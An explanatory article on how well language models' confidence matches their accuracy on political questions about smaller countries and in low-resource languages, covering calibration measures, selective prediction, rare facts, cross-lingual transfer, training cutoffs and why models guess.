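# Do language models know what they do not know about politics in smaller countries and low-resource languages?

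## What calibration is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and generates text, including answers to factual questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about politicians, parties and elections all over the world. A false answer can read as fluently as a true one, so it matters whether a model is *well calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration may differ between countries and languages, because some have far less training text than others.

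When asked who leads a small opposition party in Lesotho, a model that cannot search the web has to rely on what it learned in training. It may name the right person, or the wrong one, perhaps a leader who has since stepped down. It may be partly right, giving only a surname that several politicians share. Or it may abstain, which means declining to answer because it knows too little about the question.

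Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions on business, law, science and other fields, sort answers into the same four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, three different rates follow:

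- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Accuracy when attempted = c / (c + p + i)
- Hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Among models from 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions from GPT-5 and 22 from Haiku. When the models did attempt an answer, GPT-5 was right at most 44% of the time and Haiku at most 42%, so Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it gave far fewer answers, not because its answers were more reliable.

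Abstention also differs from topic refusal, where a chatbot declines a whole class of questions, such as anything on elections, whether or not the model knows the answer. The two can look identical in the data. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to recall particular words from well-known books, and most of the refusals on those questions concerned copyright.

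### Confidence and calibration error

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers estimate it from the model's token probabilities (how likely it rates each possible next piece of text), its internal states, repeated sampling, or a number the model states when asked.

The standard definition of calibration for neural networks comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be correct. In general, perfect calibration means that

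P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this exactly with a limited number of answers, since only a handful will share any precise confidence value. Researchers therefore put answers with similar confidence into groups, or bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

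ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those in the bin that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 90% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

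ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, uses 15 bins that each hold the same number of answers, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the usual ten bins an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. ECE figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of each gap. To show this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

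Another common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, but a low score can come from good calibration, from higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, or from questions that the model nearly always gets right. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of 200 English multiple-choice questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question answered 70.5% correctly and had a score of 0.105. The volunteer made many more mistakes but scored almost as well because the probabilities they stated fit the outcomes better.

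### How an average can hide a country

A hypothetical model answers 100 political questions and states 80% confidence each time. Sixty questions are about a country that is heavily covered in the training data. The other 40 are about a thinly covered country, meaning one that the training data contain little information about, whatever its population or language.

| | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
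|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered country | 60 | 80% | 54 | 90% | −10 points |
| Thinly covered country | 40 | 80% | 26 | 65% | +15 points |
| Both | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80% | 0 |

The model is 10 points underconfident on the 60 answers about the first country and 15 points overconfident on the 40 about the second, but its ECE is zero, the score for perfect calibration. All 100 answers fall into one bin, and the two errors cancel because 60 × 10 equals 40 × 15, leaving average confidence and accuracy both at 80%. Someone who asks only about the second country and trusts the 80% confidence will expect 20 wrong answers in every 100 and get 35.

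Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. They address this with *multicalibration*, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a chosen set of groups as well as overall.

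The cancellation happens in real data too. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined answers about computer security from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to which a separate predictor had assigned 70–80% confidence. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, but these close averages hid a large difference between two groups of answers. Accuracy was 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% on the rest, while average confidence was about the same in both groups. The predictor had already been calibrated by topic, so even a breakdown by topic was too coarse to expose the problem.

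Calibration on political questions must be reported by country and by language, because a regional average can hide differences between neighbours such as Nigeria and Cameroon. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models sort descriptions of political violence and protest in the two countries into six types of event. Four small general-purpose models were each 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on Cameroon. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 79.3% on Nigeria and 69.9% on Cameroon. The models worked from the descriptions and did not need to recall facts, so the gap is weak evidence about their political knowledge. But a model that was equally confident on both countries would have been miscalibrated on at least one.

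Reporting results by country leaves fewer questions behind each estimate. With 40 questions, as in the hypothetical example, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 15 points either way, which is as large as the overconfidence in that example. With 400 questions, the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A calibrated model may still not help users decide which answers to trust. The hypothetical model above states 80% confidence every time, so its confidence does not distinguish its 80 right answers from its 20 wrong ones. Grimbly describes a more extreme case, in which a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question has an ECE near zero.

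Researchers call this second ability discrimination and usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones, with 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Both the 80% model and Grimbly's 30% model have an AUROC of 0.5.

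The opposite failure also occurs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded 10.3% of the time, for an ECE of 0.513. Although the estimates were far too high, their AUROC was 0.714, so a mathematician could still have used them to decide which conjectures to try first.

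Training can improve one of these properties while worsening the other. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across seven languages, they found that it improved discrimination but worsened calibration when they measured confidence from token probabilities or repeated sampling.

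Poor calibration is easier to repair than a low AUROC. A developer can use questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts a model's stated confidence of 80% into, say, 65%. But if the formula keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, the AUROC does not change.

### Trading answers for fewer errors

Discrimination matters most when a model is allowed to abstain. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Two numbers describe the result, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives them in simple form. With C correct answers and E errors on N questions:

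- Coverage = (C + E) / N, the share of questions answered
- Selective risk = E / (C + E), the error rate among those answers

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has 90% confidence on 50 of them and would get 45 right, 60% confidence on 30 and would get 18 right, and 30% confidence on 20 and would get 6 right. If it answers everything, 31% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 60%, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls to 80% and its error rate to about 21%. A threshold of 90% reduces coverage to 50% and the error rate to 10%. If a model always states 80% confidence, any threshold makes it answer either every question or none. Since a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, a fair comparison between two models uses their error rates at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without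 Learning to Abstain* (2026) does.

In Grimbly's tests, recalibration did little to help models choose which questions to answer. He gave seven open models exam-style questions in 16 African languages and measured the share they could answer, taking their most confident answers first, without exceeding their error rate in English. That share was 7.6%. Recalibrating each language separately cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share essentially unchanged. With the same answers, the models could have answered about half of the questions if their confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The questions were translated and covered school and university subjects, not local politics.

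Thresholds can also affect groups unequally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers and found that abstaining improved average accuracy but often helped the weakest group, the one with the lowest accuracy, least. On one language task, answering only the more confident half of the questions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the classifier abstained more.

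In some languages, the harm may be that systems withhold correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial systems and accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively, so only the English answer was accepted. Across all 1,000 requests, the model handled 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains part of the difference, but a gap remained after Yao and colleagues adjusted for it. ECE did not reveal this gap, since no language's figure differed from that of English by more than 1.8 points.

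### The language of the question and the country it concerns

"Smaller countries" and "low-resource languages" are easy to run together. A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, such as Wolof, which millions of people speak in Senegal and neighbouring countries. The language in which someone asks a question and the country the question concerns can vary independently:

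| | About France (heavy coverage) | About Hungary (lighter coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| **Asked in English** | "Who leads the French Socialist Party?" Neither the language nor the country should cause much difficulty. | "Who leads Hungary's Democratic Coalition?" The model reads the question easily but may not know the answer. |
| **Asked in Wolof** | The French question in Wolof. The model may have learned the answer but fail to understand the question or to retrieve the fact. | The Hungarian question in Wolof. Both difficulties are present. |

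Asking a model about Hungarian politics in English and asking it about French politics in Wolof are different tests, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. Hungary is a mild example of a smaller country, and Lesotho would make the contrast sharper. Comparing answers about the same country in two languages isolates the effect of language, and comparing answers about two countries in the same language isolates the effect of the country. Many real users ask about a smaller country in a low-resource language. When a model wrongly answers a Senegalese voter who asks in Wolof about a small Senegalese party, the error alone does not show whether the language or the country caused it.

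Much of the research on calibration across languages varies only the language. Grimbly's main test consists of questions translated from English, and Terranova and colleagues chose questions that require no regional or cultural knowledge. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, conclude that multilingual models are poorly calibrated outside English, but such a finding does not necessarily apply to questions about a poorly documented country. Muki and Owolabi compare two countries but do not compare languages.

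Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, varied both the country and the language of the questions. They wrote separate sets of questions about the society, culture and geography of Britain and the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand, and asked every set in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. On general knowledge, calibration was best in English. On the country sets, the model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to be more accurate when asked in the country's own language, and its token probabilities predicted its accuracy better. Choosing the language to suit each question improved accuracy only slightly, to 79.5% from 77.7% for the best single language. But the pattern means that a low-resource language is not always purely a handicap, since most writing about local politics may be in that language. The experiment does not show how much this helps, because it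 included neither a low-resource language nor a thinly covered country.

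## Why models know less about politics in some countries

A model that answers without searching the web relies on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone. That knowledge may be weaker for Lesotho than for France because the training data rarely mention a fact or contain it only in another language, or because the fact changed after the developer collected the data. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. All of these problems can affect a single question about a small party in a country with little coverage.

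### Rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) searched training datasets for documents that mention the same people, places or organisations as a factual question and its answer. Models answered a question more accurately when the data contained more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

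Models have grown a great deal since then, and the pattern remains. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a large index of research, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training, in which it stores what it learns), the scores roughly follow this formula:

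quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in works adds 0.46 to the sum in brackets, while a tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48. So if one topic has a tenth as many works as another, a model needs about twice as many parameters to recall it equally well.

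Very rare topics require a much larger increase in model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, gave nine references on political science, but eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

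The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores. It concerns references in English, not politicians or elections, and the number of works on a topic only approximates its share of the training data, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect. The correlation also does not prove that rarity causes the errors, although *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of reasoning questions about obscure subjects, reports that Kandpal and colleagues found causal as well as correlational evidence. If the formula also holds for political facts, larger models will learn more about small countries, but slowly.

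### Differences between countries

Models also know less about some regions than others. *WorldBench* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 national statistics from the World Bank, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions. Error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, models of every size and family scored lowest on Africa and Asia. South America was among the regions with the highest scores, so the gap is not simply between rich and poor countries. North America accounts for 78% of *ListQA*'s questions, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on the regions where models are weakest.

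Models show a similar gap when they fact-check political claims. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that all the models it tested were better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South.

In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries since 2015. They took the events from Wikipedia's yearly lists and wrote the questions from the news reports and other sources those lists cite. In 12 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On events before 2023, average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's GDP but only 0.15 with its population. This fits the idea that models know less about countries with less written coverage,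 since wealthier countries tend to produce more text and a large population does not guarantee it.

The figures for individual countries are rough. For example, only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern events before 2023, so chance alone could shift the accuracy measured on them by more than 15 percentage points in either direction.

A comparison between countries can also mislead if one country's questions are harder. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by asking the same 100 questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Most concern population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. Across eight models, average accuracy in English was 49–50% for Britain and the United States but 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on Britain and the United States, but none of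 the eight exceeded 29% on Nigeria in English.

The choice of sources probably explains part of the 30-point gap. A single survey report supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that learned little from that report would fail most of the test. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that such figures are hard to learn because they appear in tables in PDF reports, while training data are mostly ordinary prose.

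This would also help to explain why the models did equally well on Britain and the United States, although far more online text is about the United States. How often a country appears in the training data only roughly indicates how often a particular fact about it appears.

Gaps in models' knowledge may be smaller for politics than for statistics. Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 on a separate set of English questions about all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the politics questions correctly, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The politics questions, about 12 per country, covered prominent facts such as capitals and leaders. A strong model can therefore know who governs Chad, the country with the lowest overall score, without knowing less prominent facts about it. The result does not show how well the model knows small parties, junior ministers or constituency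 results.

Coverage can also be thin within well-covered countries. *LocalBench*, by Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, tested models' knowledge of individual US counties. Afolabi and colleagues report that accuracy on this test was 56.8% for narrative questions and below 15.5% for numerical ones. Some of the Nigerian deficit may therefore come from a general difficulty with numbers, but that cannot explain why models did so much better on the same numerical questions about Britain and the United States.

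### Facts that stay in one language

A fact may be mentioned often in one language and almost never in others. For example, German viewers know that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but few people have reason to mention it in Korean. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used such facts to test whether a model can learn something in one language and state it in another.

They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views during 2023. From these articles they produced 384 questions, which human annotators checked, and translated each one into the other 11 languages. A model had to answer from memory. If it answered the German question correctly but failed in Korean, it had the fact but could not use it in Korean. Two scores summarise the results:

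- Overall success = answers correct in both the original language and the language tested / all questions asked
- Transfer score = answers correct in both / questions whose original-language version the model answered correctly

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success rate of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, so it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their original language (41.6 / 65.0) and lost about a third of those facts when the language changed. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script, and it also depended on the direction. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

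The test assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. This is plausible, but Goldman and colleagues could not check it for commercial models.

Newer models do better on this test, partly because they know more. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 20 models and found that accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the original language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly, against 18.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. But the larger model was no better at transferring a given fact between languages. If either model always answered a question correctly in the original language, it had roughly an 82% chance of answering it correctly in another. The paper does find clear progress in transfer itself over time.

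Only the companies can see what most commercial models are trained on, so Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data themselves in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, so the model could learn those facts in Persian only by transferring them from English. They tested it by having it choose between the correct answer and four plausible alternatives. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not transfer.

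Of the 500 facts, 114 were about subjects from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world, and these facts hardly transferred. Their subjects appeared orders of magnitude less often in the English data than globally famous ones, which led the model to fail on them in another language. The model had 572 million parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots, which may transfer more. Still, the experiment suggests that English text cannot easily make up for missing text in a local language, because English sources rarely cover local subjects well.

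Could asking in the local language help instead? The country questions of Xue and colleagues gave some reason to think so, but for French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Afolabi and colleagues put every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Averaged over the eight models, English was best and Yorùbá worst:

| Language of the question | United States | Britain | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
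| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Accuracy was lowest on Yorùbá questions about Nigeria, although much Yorùbá text presumably concerns Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by more points on questions about Britain and the United States, because accuracy on those countries was higher to begin with. The size of the drop also varied widely between models. On questions about Nigeria, GPT-5.6 fell from 28% in English to 22% in Yorùbá, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. Letting the models answer in English when the questions were in Nigerian languages changed average accuracy by less than two points, so difficulty writing in those languages was not the main cause of the drop.

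In TiEBe, models' average accuracy in the national language was within three points of their accuracy in English for 10 of 16 countries. The large drops were in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Tok Pisin draws most of its vocabulary from English, but this did not prevent a large drop as it seems to have done for Nigerian Pidgin, in which the models in NaijaFacts lost less than three points.

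Whether language or missing knowledge is the greater obstacle also depends on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues contrast their results with those of Tonja and colleagues (2026), who found that language was the greater obstacle in questions about everyday African culture. Both obstacles probably affect political questions. A model may have learned a president's name but be unable to interpret the question in Yorùbá, and it may lack a local election result in every language.

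Models answer much more accurately when they can read the relevant text. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success on ECLeKTic was 34.5% from memory and 94.3% when it could read the source article, even when the question was in a different language. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only one article contained the answer, the commercial models mostly found it whatever the language of the question. When the articles disagreed, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so asking the same question in Bengali and in English can produce different answers.

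### New leaders and new parties

Political facts also go out of date, for example when a minister resigns or a new party overtakes the old ones, as Hungary's Tisza did in 2024. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff date, so it needs a search to find later changes.

In TiEBe, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell sharply for those from 2023 to 2025, when most of the models had reached their training cutoffs. Most models also declined to answer more often about the later events. GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points on all events but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from more recent training data.

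The same cutoff may do more harm for a country with little coverage. Suppose a party leader in France and one in Lesotho both resign after ten years, four months before a model's cutoff. Thousands of French articles name the new leader before the training data end. In Lesotho a handful may do so, compared with ten years of text naming the old one. The model could then keep giving the old name even though its training data contain the new one, so its effective cutoff for Lesotho would be earlier than the developer states. Smith and colleagues cite work on such "knowledge overshadowing", in which common facts suppress related but rarer ones.

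This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In TiEBe, nine countries trailed the United States by at least 20 points on events before 2023, and 12 did when later events were included. The increase may reflect a wider gap on recent events, or just differences in how many of each country's questions are about recent events. For example, 78% of the questions about the Democratic Republic of the Congo concern 2023–2025, against 31% of those about the United States, so the newer events would lower the Congolese average more than the US average even if they were equally hard for both countries. A better test would compare changes of office in several countries at the same distance from the cutoff.

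Models can get old facts wrong too. In NaijaFacts, accuracy was 9.2% on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census and 8.6% on those from a 2024 survey. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that an outdated training cutoff does not explain models' lower accuracy on Nigeria. However, only three of the questions draw on the census, and a census result, unlike the name of a minister, does not change once it is published. A later cutoff could help a great deal with questions about officeholders, but it is unlikely to help much with statistics that no model learned.

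### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never encoded the fact, meaning that it did not store it in training, or because it encoded the fact but cannot recall it when asked an ordinary question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact, the study gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts on either task. To check recall, the study asked four questions without the article, two in the same direction as the article and two in reverse, as in "Who leads this party?" and "Which party does this person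 lead?" A model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time.

The most capable models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they could not recall 25–33% of the facts without "thinking", the extra text a model can generate to work through a question before answering. With thinking, that share fell to 11–12%.

Does this hold for rare facts? Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views with those from the fifth with the most. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

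| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Out of 100 facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, the model had stored about 95, but it could recall only about 60 directly and 79 with thinking. Most of its failures on rare Wikipedia facts were therefore failures of recall. This does not hold for small models. Gemma 3 1B had not stored 85% of all the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

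The finding may not extend to the politics of a country that has little written about it. Every fact in the test came from a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. Even a subject with a rarely viewed page is far better documented than a party with no page. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that do not change over time, which excludes the current holders of political offices. They count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds once, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions, which is a much stricter standard. A model that can name a party's leader but cannot name the party from the leader counts as a failure of recall, even though many users would have received the right answer.

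Afolabi and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that most of the Nigerian statistics are missing from the models, because the models fail in every language and do no better when allowed to reply in English. But a model that had stored a figure and could not recall it might fail in the same way. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored a fact, and NaijaFacts has no such test. The two results are compatible if models have stored most of what Wikipedia contains but little of what appears only in official reports.

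Sometimes a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it when asked in another language. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 41.4%, and giving it the title of the source article raised the figure to 47.4%. Neither hint was meant to contain the answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) had models explore a question through other languages before answering, which improved transfer on the same test by up to 21%. It also helped with facts that were available in the language of the question. A user who asks in Hausa may therefore get a wrong answer that the same model could have avoided by trying the question in English first.

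### Unfamiliar parties

Differences exist between parties as well as countries. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how predictable the texts of different parties were to ten models, five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The texts were party manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and debates in the European Parliament, from three datasets in 37 languages.

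Their main measure, perplexity, comes from a model's token probabilities. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, P(t), and for a text of L tokens

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(t))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

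Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were, from 0 for the least predictable to 4 for the most, in ten languages with enough manifestos from each family. They used a related measure that adjusts for the number of characters. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model, and social democratic parties between 3.0 and 3.3. The ranking hardly changed after instruction tuning, which suggests that it comes from the original training data. Conservative parties were more predictable than liberal ones, so the ranking does not run evenly from left to right. In the European Parliament, the large centre-left and centre-right groups both had lower perplexity than most of the smaller groups.

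Portugal shows the pattern within one country. For each party, Lerner and Yvon report the average information in a text, −log₂ P(t), in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability of the text. They matched the lengths of the parties' texts within each dataset. These are the figures for the largest base model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Party | Speeches (bits) | Manifestos (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left Bloc | 574 | 125 |
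| Communist Party | 539 | 120 |
| Socialist Party | 521 | 117 |
| Social Democratic Party (centre-right) | 556 | 126 |
| Livre | 598 | 122 |
| People–Animals–Nature | 570 | 113 |
| CDS – People's Party | 596 | 124 |
| Liberal Initiative | 579 | 127 |
| Chega (far right) | 592 | 141 |

Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models predict the Socialists' texts best and those of the Left Bloc and Chega worst. This model's results match that ranking less clearly. Chega's manifestos are clearly the least predictable, needing about 21% more bits than the Socialists', but its speeches are about as predictable as those of Livre, a small left-wing party, and the conservative CDS. Chega was founded only in 2019, so its texts may be unfamiliar because the party is new as well as because of its views. Without access to the training data, Lerner and Yvon could not separate such explanations.

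Perplexity does not measure factual knowledge. Slogans, rare words and an unusual style can all raise it, and a false sentence in familiar language can have a lower perplexity than a true one in unfamiliar language. Lerner and Yvon found that parties with higher perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations, but they did not ask the models any questions about the parties. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that assigns high perplexity to Chega's manifesto is any less likely to name the party's leader correctly.

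## Why models answer when they do not know

A model that does not know an answer could say so, but it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They argue that models hallucinate because pretraining creates a habit of guessing and post-training fails to remove it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot, partly through instruction tuning.

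### Facts that appear once in training

A base model imitates its training text. Most documents that mention a legislator's constituency state it, and very few say that the writer doesn't know. So the model will tend to state a constituency too, whether or not it has learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will be wrong by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the argument, which does not allow for models that can answer "I don't know".

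Here is a hypothetical example with the constituencies of past and present legislators in two countries:

| | Well-covered country | Thinly covered country |
|---|---|---|
| Times the training data state a legislator's constituency | 10,000 | 500 |
| Legislators whose constituency appears exactly once | 100 | 200 |
| Share of statements that are the only one of their kind | 1% | 40% |

The last row is the *singleton rate*. According to a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of things seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If people ask about legislators as often as the training text mentions them, about 1% of questions on the first country and 40% on the second will concern someone whose constituency the model has never seen. If there are hundreds of constituencies, a guess will almost always be wrong. The model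 may have memorised all 200 of the facts that appear once, but their number is still useful for estimating how often people will ask about facts that never appear.

The formal result states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration.

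The corrections limit where the result applies. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so 2/E is only about half a percentage point. But when the question is which of two parties a legislator belongs to, there is only one wrong answer, and the formula guarantees nothing because a guess has an even chance of being right. The argument therefore fits constituencies, birthdays and vote totals better than party membership in a two-party system. The third term is large for small samples, at about 90 percentage points for 10,000 statements and 1.5 for 100 million, so the figures in the table are estimates that the theorem does not guarantee.

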